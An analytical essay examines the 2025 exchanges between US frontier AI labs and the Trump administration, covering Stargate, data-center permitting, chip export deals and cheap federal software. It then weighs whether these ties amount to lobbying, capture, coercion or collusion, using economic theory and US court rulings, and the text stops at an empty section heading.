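# The 2025 Ties Between AI Laboratories and the US Government: Ordinary Lobbying or a Collusion Risk?

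## What the companies and the government exchanged in 2025

During 2025, the American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems grew much closer to President Donald Trump's second administration. The administration dropped rules the companies disliked, set out to speed up permits for their data centers, helped them sell abroad and bought their software. The companies pledged to invest in the United States, let federal agencies use their products for a dollar or less, and publicly praised the president's AI policy. Observers disagree about what this amounted to. Firms in every industry court whoever governs, but some AI safety researchers think these particular ties could one day help a small group misuse state power.

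A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Training and running a large model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly from Nvidia, in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Several labs rent those data centers from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Because the labs depend on so many other firms, a federal decision about chips or power lines can matter a great deal to a lab even if the lab isn't named in it.

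Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the administration relied on four older powers. The first is procurement, the buying of goods and services for federal agencies. The second is export control, under which companies need a license from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to many foreign countries. The third is compute permitting, the approval of the land, power connections and environmental reviews that large AI data centers need. States and localities handle most of this permitting, but federal agencies are involved when a project uses federal land or money or affects protected waters and species. The fourth is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to the agencies. A president can issue one without Congress and a successor can cancel it the same way, but it cannot repeal a statute.

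In order of date, the main exchanges of 2025 ran as follows.

| Date | Event | What companies received | What the administration received | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety | An end to federal reporting of safety tests | A kept campaign promise | All developers of very large models |
| January 21 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate at the White House | A presidential endorsement | A $500 billion investment pledge on the second day of the term | OpenAI and its partners |
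| May 13 | The Commerce Department abandons the AI diffusion rule | Fewer limits on chip sales abroad | Freedom to bargain country by country | Chipmakers and cloud companies first, labs second |
| May 13–22 | Data-center deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Customers, capital and sites | Diplomatic agreements and promises of Gulf investment | Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and a few others |
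| July 23 | AI Action Plan and permitting order | Shorter reviews, access to federal land, possible financial aid | A faster build-out, which it had made a national priority | Any builder of a large data center |
| August–September | Near-free software for federal agencies | An early place in government offices | AI tools at token prices | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others |
| September 4 | White House dinner | Time with the president | Public thanks and investment figures | The executives who came |
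| November 24–December 18 | Genesis Mission order and agreements | A part in the work of the national laboratories | Company models and computing for federal science | 24 organizations |

### The repeal and Stargate

Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order within hours of his inauguration. The order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but they never needed permission to release a model, so the relief was modest. The law and policy journal Just Security pointed out that the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal, so it is hard to see the repeal as a favor in return for anything the companies did in 2025.

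The next day Trump stood in the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. He introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) more cautiously said that the venture "intends to invest" that sum over four years, that $100 billion would come immediately, and that the partners were still finalizing definitive agreements. The announcement mentioned no federal money and said the data centers, which were for OpenAI, would be funded with initial equity from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

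Trump therefore contributed mostly publicity, and he got publicity in return. Lazzaro (2025), in *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech*, thought the announcement looked like earlier deals and loose plans combined "to give Trump an early political win". The history of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, supports her view. Builders began clearing land there in May 2024, while Biden was president, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a reconstruction from satellite images, filings and company statements.

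Still, Stargate did lead to construction. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites, as Fortune (2025) reported, and by the end of that year two of Abilene's eight buildings were running. Epoch AI put the capital cost of those two at $7.8 billion, less than 2% of the headline figure of $500 billion. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned, about the peak demand of New York City, but only Abilene was operating. By then OpenAI had dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene, and Microsoft had taken over the adjacent site. Epoch AI estimates that all eight Abilene buildings were running by November 2026, at a cost of $31.2 billion, or about 6% of the $500 billion. That cost excludes spending on the unfinished sites.

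### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

In his first week, Trump also ordered his staff to write an AI action plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what it should include. TechTarget reported that the office received more than 8,700 submissions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed one on March 13 in which the company was unusually open about wanting a trade with the government.

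Lehane (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate, in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from state AI bills, of which he counted 781 that year. Federal staff could test models on secure government premises and would be kept informed about risks and new capabilities. The companies would get classified intelligence about threats, easier routes to federal contracts, and liability protections. Those protections would include preemption of state rules on frontier model security, meaning that federal action would override or block those rules. As an example of such rules, he cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) also described the proposal as relief in return for voluntary access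 to models.

Lehane's offer is easy to overstate. He made it in a public document and on behalf of companies of all sizes. He admitted in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so he was asking the White House for something it could not deliver alone. The fight over state AI laws did later move to Congress. Google, like OpenAI, wanted federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules", as quoted by TechTarget. Just Security compared submissions from companies, think tanks and civil-society groups and found that preemption, energy and export controls came up repeatedly.

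Lehane listed preventing governments from using AI tools "to amass power and control their citizens" among the principles of what he called democratic AI, a concern close to that of the safety researchers. He did not return to it in any of the five sets of proposals that follow, which deal with preemption, exports, copyright, infrastructure and federal adoption.

### The Action Plan and the permitting order

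The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, on July 23. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, but is not binding by itself. It complains that environmental permitting and other regulations "make it almost impossible to build" digital infrastructure in the United States, as quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*. Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), works in stages.

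A builder first needs a "Qualifying Project". Two kinds of project can become one. The first is a data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. The second is anything such a data center depends on, from power lines, gas pipelines and turbines to chip factories and networking equipment. Either kind qualifies if it passes any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
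- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The second test repeats the definition of a data center almost word for word, so every large AI data center passes without its owner having to ask for a favor. The other tests matter for projects such as power plants and factories. The designation test has no criteria.

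The Commerce Department must then set up financial support for these projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). The order appropriates no money and applies only as far as existing law and budgets allow.

Most of the text concerns reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before they take it. Trump told officials to shorten this and related procedures in several ways:

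- Agencies had ten days to list their existing categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that normally have no significant effect and so escape a full study. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones for data centers.
- Where federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid does not by itself trigger a study.
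- The federal permitting council may put projects on a public dashboard with a schedule for expedited review, under a 2015 law, and then move eligible ones into that law's fuller fast track.
- The Environmental Protection Agency is to rewrite or add rules under the clean air, clean water, toxic substances and contaminated-site laws wherever they affect these projects, on private as well as federal land.
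- Wildlife officials are to hold one consultation on endangered species for ten years' worth of common construction work.
- The Army had 180 days to consider whether data centers need their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and waterways.

The order also covers land. The Environmental Protection Agency must identify polluted former industrial sites for reuse. After consulting industry, the interior and energy departments must offer sites they control, and they must consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors should get them. The Pentagon may lease land on military bases. The order requires competition for those leases but not for the interior and energy sites, though other laws may require it there.

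The order offers shorter reviews to anyone who builds at sufficient scale, but it gives money and land only to sponsors that officials pick. If an administration wanted to reward a friendly company, it could do so through those picks. The environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many of the changes would need new regulations, which take a long time to write and are often challenged in court.

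OpenAI got part of what it had asked for. Lehane had requested categorical exclusions, loans, tax credits and federal purchase commitments, and the order has a counterpart to each. But he presented the financial items as solutions "already proposed by this Administration", so the administration may have influenced some of OpenAI's requests. A week before leaving office, Biden had also signed an order to lease federal sites for data centers and speed up their permits. Trump's order revoked Biden's and opened federal land again. The visible difference between the two is in the power supply. Biden had paired data centers with clean energy, while Trump's list of qualifying equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but leaves out wind and solar.

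In an October letter to the same White House office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "was pleased" with the Action Plan and with a recent Energy Department move on state-by-state energy procedures. The letter also recommended priorities for 2026.

### Chips and the Gulf

Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI diffusion rule in the last days of his term. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy advanced American chips freely, China and a few others could buy almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. This went further than OpenAI had wanted. Lehane had proposed keeping the three tiers, moving many more countries into the top one and removing country caps on computing power. The outcome was closer to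 what Nvidia wanted, as it had attacked the rule from the start.

Trump was in Riyadh that same day. Nvidia and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a first sale of 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Two days later the American and Emirati governments presented a plan for a 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. On May 22 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco joined the Emirati company G42 in a 1-gigawatt portion of the campus, called Stargate UAE. The Emiratis promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

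These were announcements, and the chips still needed export licenses. When the administration dropped a general rule, it gave up a fixed limit but could still veto sales case by case. It withheld approval for G42 and Humain until November, when the Commerce Department authorized each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips.

### Cheap software, a dinner and the Genesis Mission

In August the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would sell any agency a year of ChatGPT's business version for $1. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered its product for 47 cents per agency, and xAI followed in September at 42 cents. These prices bring in almost no revenue, so the companies probably hoped that officials would get used to their products,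 and agencies would build routines around them, and that the agencies would later pay full price. The Pentagon offered larger sums, signing agreements with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million but did not guarantee that amount.

The September 4 dinner produced no agreement. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and other executives thanked Trump in front of the cameras and told him how much they would invest. Zuckerberg named at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone then picked him up telling Trump that he had not been sure which number the president wanted. Zuckerberg later said he had two real figures in mind, for different periods, but nobody at the dinner signed anything committing Meta to either.

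On November 24 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to apply AI to scientific research using the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. On December 18 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, so the program did not favor one lab over its rivals. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record an intention to work together and usually don't commit either side to spending money.

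### Who ended up with what

What the two sides gave is hard to compare. The administration gave mostly legal acts, several of which took effect at once and cost it nothing. The companies gave mostly pledges. An investment pledge is an unusual thing to give, because the company spends the money on its own buildings and keeps them. The government gains jobs, tax revenue and a success to announce. The jobs can be fewer than the ceremonies suggest. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones for a data center at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

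Most of the legal relief of 2025 went to the whole industry, including labs that had kept their distance from Trump. But a general policy can end up benefiting one firm, as happened with federal land. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centers, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. One was another former uranium plant, at Portsmouth in southern Ohio. In March 2026 three cabinet secretaries went there to announce a 10-gigawatt data center with SoftBank, OpenAI's lead partner in Stargate, and SoftBank's affiliate SB Energy. The department tied the project to a trade agreement with Japan that included $33.3 billion for gas-fired power, according to WTOP News' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). Five months later OpenAI said it would lease most of the campus, as Forster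 reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026).

That sequence does not show favoritism. Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio* reports that the campus covers private as well as federal land and that its first computing capacity should arrive in 2028. Other sites went to other firms. The department chose the investment company Brookfield for Paducah. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reported that talks with possible users of the space were still going on in July 2026 and that construction should end in 2031. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease after a competitive request for proposals, though MeriTalk stressed that this was not yet a final award. Portsmouth does show how much an AI company's supply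 of computing power can come to depend on a few officials' decisions about one site.

On one view, the companies adjusted their conduct and public positions to please whichever administration was in power, and would have done much the same under a Democratic president. On this view, competitors, courts, Congress and elections keep such dealings from turning into a joint abuse of power.

Some AI safety researchers argue instead that the exchanges make the companies and the government depend on each other for things they cannot easily get elsewhere, so each is less willing to check the other. They think AI makes this more dangerous than older alliances between business and government, because a small group with capable enough systems might seize power without the help of soldiers and officials, who could once have stopped it by refusing.

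## How lobbying, capture, coercion and collusion differ

The two sides disagree partly about how to classify these ties. A company that argues for a rule is lobbying, and an official who threatens a company until it gives in is coercing it. An arrangement that benefits both at the public's expense is collusion. From outside, all three can look the same, with an executive visiting the White House and a policy changing some weeks later. Economists and courts have tried to distinguish them, but for different purposes, and their definitions don't always match.

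### Lobbying

Lobbying is an attempt to influence official decisions through argument, information or lawful political spending. OpenAI's public submission of March 2025 is a clear example.

The standard model of the spending side comes from two economists who were studying tariffs, Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*. It has two stages. Each organized industry first offers the government a schedule of contributions, with a different amount for each policy the government might choose. The government then picks the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

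G = C + aW

Here C is total contributions and W is public welfare, both in dollars, and a is the weight the government puts on welfare. If a is 4, the government will adopt a policy that costs the public $1 million only if the policy brings in more than $4 million in contributions. If a is zero, the government considers only contributions. As a grows, lobbies get less for their money.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an article also called *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on American import barriers in 1983. The pattern of protection broadly fit the model, but to their surprise, the government's estimated weight on welfare was many times larger than its weight on contributions. Industries got far less protection than they would have from a government that cared mainly about contributions. This is mildly reassuring about American lobbying, though an estimate from trade policy in 1983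 can't show how any administration treats chips or data centers.

The equation does not distinguish a lawful contribution from a bribe, since both are payments that depend on policy. Lobbying is acceptable because of conditions outside the model: the spending is legal, rivals and opponents can lobby too, and voters can find out about it and object.

### Capture

Regulatory capture steers a public agency toward the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

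Stigler began with the state's power to compel, which even the largest company lacks. An industry can use this power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes while promoting complements (products that make its own more useful), or fix prices. Cash is often the least attractive option, because new firms will enter the industry and claim a share. Stigler thought this explained why American oil refiners had import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners as much. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

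Quicker permits and federal land for data centers are what Stigler's list would class as help with a complement, like subsidized airports for airlines. Stigler also expected every powerful industry to seek entry barriers, but these are harder to find in the 2025 measures, and any sufficiently large builder could use the permitting order. Some scholars still expect entry barriers to follow once governments write detailed AI rules. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will shape such rules in their own favor, because each company has a lot at stake while each member of the public has very little. He would prefer to leave most new technology to general law, such as the law of fraud and injury.

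The weakness in Stigler's approach is that he inferred the purpose of regulations from their effects. In one test, he compared state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads mostly ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. That fits his theory, but almost every policy helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. A rule can also favor big firms and still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts much of Stigler's argument, made this point about drug approval, where established companies can bear the cost of proving safety more easily than small ones, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

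Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

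They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped, or if both it and the agency were replaced. Critics who conclude that capture alone justifies abolition haven't compared how the public would fare with and without the regulation.

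The repeal of the AI diffusion rule shows how hard it is to prove capture. Nvidia campaigned against the rule and the repeal followed, which is evidence of intent, action and a shift toward the company's interest. But the Commerce Department gave its own reasons, among them that the rule insulted friendly countries by putting them in a lower tier, and it might have acted without Nvidia's campaign. One would also need to show that the public was better off with the rule. Writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the purposes of statutes. A statute governs chip exports, but no general statute covered the safety of AI models in 2025, so a charge of capture there would have little support.

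### Influence, state capture and administrative corruption

In the American literature, "capture" usually refers to the capture of one agency. Around 2000, researchers connected with the World Bank needed a broader term, because a few businessmen in several formerly communist countries seemed to be buying the laws themselves. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann sorted what they found into three kinds in *Seize the state, seize the day*.

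| Kind | What the firm affects | How |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The making of laws and rules | Size, connections and repeated dealings, without private payments |
| State capture | The making of laws and rules | Private payments to officials |
| Administrative corruption | The application of existing rules | Private payments to officials |

A company that pays for a presidential decree engages in state capture, while one that pays an inspector to overlook a violation engages in administrative corruption. Using a 1999 survey of more than 3,000 firms, Hellman and colleagues found that administrative corruption, unlike the other two practices they studied, brought firms no specific benefit. Hellman and Schankerman (2000) used the same survey in *Intervention, corruption and capture* and added a second condition for capture, that only a few firms have the influence. If influence is spread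 widely and evenly, they argued, firms can compete for favors without distorting the economy nearly as much.

By this scheme, the frontier labs had influence in 2025. They helped shape federal policy, but no lab is known to have privately paid an official for a rule. The line between influence and capture has blurred since 2000, however. In an essay for R4D, a development nonprofit, one of the originators of the term state capture argues that it can be entirely legal, since those who write the rules can legalize what they do. Ismail (2025) reports that writers now generally use the term for high-level corruption involving close collusion between the executive and a narrow group, usually wealthy businesspeople. That usage combines capture with collusion, but the two are worth separating because officials can steer policy toward a company for years out of conviction, without any bargain.

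### Coercion

The pressure described so far comes from companies, but Hellman and Schankerman found that officials also put pressure on firms, multiplying regulations so that firms would pay to escape them. Within a country, firms that paid more in bribes faced less interference in their decisions, but countries with more bribery also had more interference. Their explanation was that politicians can shape the rules to give themselves more discretion, and so more to bargain with. Honest officials also gain bargaining power from discretion, as the Commerce Department did when it dropped the diffusion rule.

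Coercion is the use of official threats to obtain something the government could not lawfully order, or has not ordered by law. An agency that threatens to fine a company for breaking a safety rule is enforcing the rule. It is coercing the company if it threatens the fine to get something unrelated, such as a change in what the company publishes. A company may announce a coerced decision enthusiastically, so its public statements are weak evidence of whether it was coerced.

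Whether a deal is coercion or a corrupt bargain depends on how the company would have fared if officials had simply applied the law. If the deal leaves the company better off than that, it has received a favor, and the deal is a corrupt bargain. It is coercion if the company gave something up under threat only to get the treatment it was already entitled to.

### Collusion

Collusion is a side bargain in which officials and a company use their powers to help each other at the expense of those they answer to. The basic theory comes from the economist Jean Tirole, who considered organizations with three levels in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). A principal wants work done but cannot watch it closely, so a supervisor watches the agent who does the work and reports to the principal. His examples include shareholders, a manager and workers, as well as voters, their government and a regulated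 firm. The supervisor can cover for the agent, and the agent can reward the supervisor for doing so.

The agent seldom pays in cash, because the principal could discover the payment and use it as evidence. Tirole mentions defense contractors that hire the officials they have dealt with, take the blame for the government's failures or hold back from criticizing its decisions. The principal may see these favors and still be unable to act, because each has an innocent explanation. The contractor may have hired the official for his talent, for example. The parties don't need a written agreement if they expect to deal with each other for years, because each can punish the other for cheating.

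Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, turned this into a model of regulation, with Congress as principal, an agency as supervisor and a firm as agent. The firm knows how cheaply it can produce, and the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency tells Congress that costs are low, the firm loses its excess profit. If the agency claims to have learned nothing, the firm keeps it. A side bargain pays when

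V / (1 + λ) > R

V is what the agency's silence is worth to the firm. R is how much more the supervisor gets for reporting honestly than for staying silent. λ (lambda) is the waste in hidden favors, so the firm must spend $1 + λ to give the supervisor something worth $1.

In an example with invented numbers, an official who tests software for an agency finds a serious fault in a company's product. An honest report would cost the company $900,000 in lost sales. Reporting the fault is worth $500,000 to the official, in promotion and reputation. Hidden favors are inefficient, so the company spends $1.50 for every $1 of benefit it gives him (λ = 0.5). The most it can offer him is worth $900,000 / 1.5, or $600,000. That is more than the $500,000 he would gain by reporting the fault, so the two can strike a bargain. The company could win him over by spending $750,000 and come out $150,000 ahead.

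Congress could break this bargain in several ways. If disclosure rules raised the company's cost to $2 for each $1 of benefit to the official, its best offer would fall to $450,000. If the agency bought less from this supplier, so that an honest report cost the company only $600,000, the best offer would fall to $400,000. Congress could also raise the official's reward for honesty above $600,000. Laffont and Tirole stress the second method, lowering the stakes, although this gives the firm less reason to become efficient. The threat of collusion can therefore harm the public even where nobody colludes, because the public bears the burden of the precautions. Tirole's examples include outside auditors, officials who change posts often, and rigid rules that leave the supervisor nothing to decide. The permitting order of July 2025 mixes rigid rules, such as its 100-megawatt threshold, with open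 discretion.

When the supervisor is a president, the voters are the principal, and Congress acts partly on their behalf. This changes all three terms in the condition. Voters reward a president mainly with reelection, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so R shrinks to his party's prospects, his reputation and the risk of impeachment. V can be very large, since one licensing decision may be worth billions of dollars to a company. λ may be very low or even negative. For instance, a company that pledges to build what it had already planned does the president a favor at almost no cost to itself.

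This makes collusion possible at the top but does not show that it happened. A president also acts under far more scrutiny than a software tester, and a favored company's rivals have good reason to complain. Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress seeks the public's welfare, which they admitted was an oversimplification. They suggested another reading, in which the supervisor is the agency together with the members of Congress who oversee it. That reading may be better for 2025, since Trump's party controlled both houses.

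The definition of collusion used here also covers more than Tirole's model, in which the supervisor only hides information. An official can also steer a contract or harass a competitor, and a company can use its own products and data on the official's behalf. The same condition applies if R includes everything the official would lose by taking part, but the possible damage is greater.

### What courts can reach

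Federal bribery law covers much less than this. A prosecutor must show that an official took something of value in return for an official act, and the Supreme Court reads "official act" narrowly. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), Governor Bob McDonnell of Virginia and his wife had accepted about $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. The Court unanimously threw out the conviction, holding that an official act is a formal exercise of government power on a specific matter and that setting up a meeting does not by itself qualify.

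The timing of a payment also matters. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), an Indiana city had bought trash trucks for about $1.1 million from a dealer that later paid the mayor $13,000. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the federal statute for state and local officials forbids bribes but not gratuities, meaning rewards given afterward without a prior agreement. A separate law does forbid gratuities to federal officials. But under *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999), prosecutors must tie the gift to a particular official act, so the law does not cover a gift meant to build general goodwill. Presidents are harder still to prosecute, because *Trump v. United States* (2024) gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts and restricted the evidence that prosecutors may use about those acts.

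These rulings do not cover most of what Tirole described. Praise, silence and investment announcements are hard to treat as bribes, and experienced parties rarely need to state the terms of an exchange.

Judges have been firmer about coercion, at least where speech is involved. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to drop it, but may not threaten a third party with official action to punish or suppress the group's views. Anthropic made a related argument in 2026 when it sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain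 risk designation.

*Vullo* doesn't help a company whose only grievance is that officials want its money. A company that wins the argument may still get no remedy. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. And a company can use the decision only if it is willing to sue the people who decide its licenses and contracts.

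### Hard cases

Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural committee, and Altman gave $1 million of his own money. The law sets no upper limit on such gifts but requires the committee to disclose them. If a donor asks for nothing, the gift is lawful political spending, and under *Sun-Diamond* it would be very hard to prosecute. It also fits badly with Grossman and Helpman's model, in which lobbies offer different sums for different policies. It could be a first payment in the sort of unwritten relationship that Tirole described. It could equally be a precaution, particularly for Meta, since Trump had written in 2024 that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in the election. When most large competitors give the same amount, none of them gains much advantage, which makes precaution the likelier motive, though the gift alone can't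 establish it.

The Nvidia deal put an explicit price on export licenses. In April 2025 the administration required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier export limits. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would receive licenses and pay the government 15% of their revenue from these Chinese sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. A 2018 statute forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an export license, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published any regulation implementing the arrangement. In December Trump offered to allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. In January 2026 the administration set a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which let it collect from chips that passed through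 on their way to China.

No official pocketed the money, so the deal was not ordinary bribery. People who agree on the facts of the deal can still disagree about whether it was collusion or coercion, because that depends on whether the H20 was too great a national security risk to sell to China, which is disputed. If it was, the deal was collusion, because Nvidia bought an exception and the public bore the risk. If the chip was safe to sell, the deal was coercion, because officials withheld a license they should have granted and charged Nvidia for it.

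On August 7, the same month, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan met him four days later. On August 22 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which Intel was already due to receive under earlier federal awards. The sequence looks like coercion, since Intel gave up shares for money it had mostly been due to receive without doing so. But Intel also got the funds sooner and with fewer conditions, and it gained a shareholder unusually able to help it. Intel published the main terms, and the government agreed to take no board seat and, with some exceptions, to vote its shares with the board. Intel makes chips and is not a frontier lab, so the case matters mostly as evidence of how this administration bargains.

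An older case comes closer to collusion. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The agency also collected records of domestic calls in bulk. It needed access to the telephone companies' networks, and several companies secretly cooperated. The administration assured them in writing that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress required judges to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that a company had received those assurances. A federal appeals court upheld this immunity in 2011.

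In this case, officials and companies had used their powers for each other's benefit, hidden from the court and most of Congress. The companies could answer that they were helping in an emergency, had reason to trust the government's word, and were protected by Congress when it learned of the program. But when a principal such as Congress forgives a side bargain afterward, it makes the next one less risky.

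Joseph Nacchio, who was head of the telephone company Qwest in 2001, claimed that the NSA approached him in February of that year, before the September 11 attacks. He said that he declined because he thought the request was illegal, and that the government then denied Qwest a large contract. He made these claims while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007. The government disputed his account, and the trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence, so no court decided whether the account was true. If it was, the same program relied on cooperation from some companies and coercion of another.

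### Five observable tests

Motives are usually out of reach in such cases, but some features of a deal can be checked from outside.

1. Is the benefit general or specific to a firm? A rule that any qualifying company can use gives officials little to trade. A general rule may still suit one firm best, so one has to look at who actually qualifies.
2. Is it reciprocal? The question is whether each side's contribution depended on the other's. A gift followed by a favor is weaker evidence than a license with a price attached.
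3. Are the terms public? Publication lets rivals, reporters and Congress object, and so raises the cost of a corrupt bargain. It doesn't make a bad bargain a good one.
4. Can a firm refuse without punishment? The best evidence is what happened to a company that did refuse. Where none has, nobody can tell whether the others were willing.
5. Does oversight weaken? A deal is more dangerous if it leaves a court, an agency or Congress less able or less willing to check either party afterward.

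The second and fifth tests matter most for collusion, and the fourth for coercion. Applied to the cases above, the tests give these answers.

| Test | Inaugural gift | Nvidia | Intel | Telephone companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific benefit? | None identified | Yes, to Nvidia and AMD | Yes | Yes, to those that cooperated |
| Reciprocal? | Not visibly | Yes, explicitly | Yes | Yes: access for legal protection |
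| Public terms? | The amount, after the event | Partly | Mostly | No, until press reports |
| Free to refuse? | Unknown | Yes, but at the cost of the Chinese sales | Doubtful | Disputed by Qwest's former head |
| Weaker oversight? | Not from the gift alone | Possibly: export controls now earn revenue | Possibly: the government part-owns a firm it regulates | Yes: no court orders, and later no lawsuits |

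## The case that this was routine accommodation

On the most ordinary reading of the 2025 ties, the companies were accommodating the government as they habitually accommodate whoever holds power, and they would have tried to please Kamala Harris too if she had won. The argument has four premises.

1. Large firms court every administration.
2. The frontier labs courted Biden's.
3. The labs' political spending in 2025 was ordinary for companies of their size.
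4. The policies they gained had political support that did not depend on them.

If all four hold, the exchanges of 2025 continued an old pattern and need no special explanation. That would be true even if the executives did not mean what they told Trump and the policies were not good.

People who see the ties as routine tend to defend one part of the argument at a time. Jörg Spenkuch, an economist at Northwestern University who studies campaign money, doubts the inference that a donation leads to a favor. Some observers suspected Trump of repaying energy companies for their donations, but he had backed the sector since the start of his candidacy. "What we don't know is what would have happened if these corporations hadn't donated," Spenkuch says in Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?*.

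Lobbyists describe their work in even more innocent terms. Bruce Mehlman, whose clients include IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, met Trump at the White House with technology executives in December 2025. He told Bloomberg Government (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025) that he has spent his career "explaining Washington to Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley to Washington". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2025 that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics". The same statement listed his company's work for Trump's agencies. All of them except Spenkuch have a stake in the answer, so the premises need checking against the record.

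### The same companies under Biden

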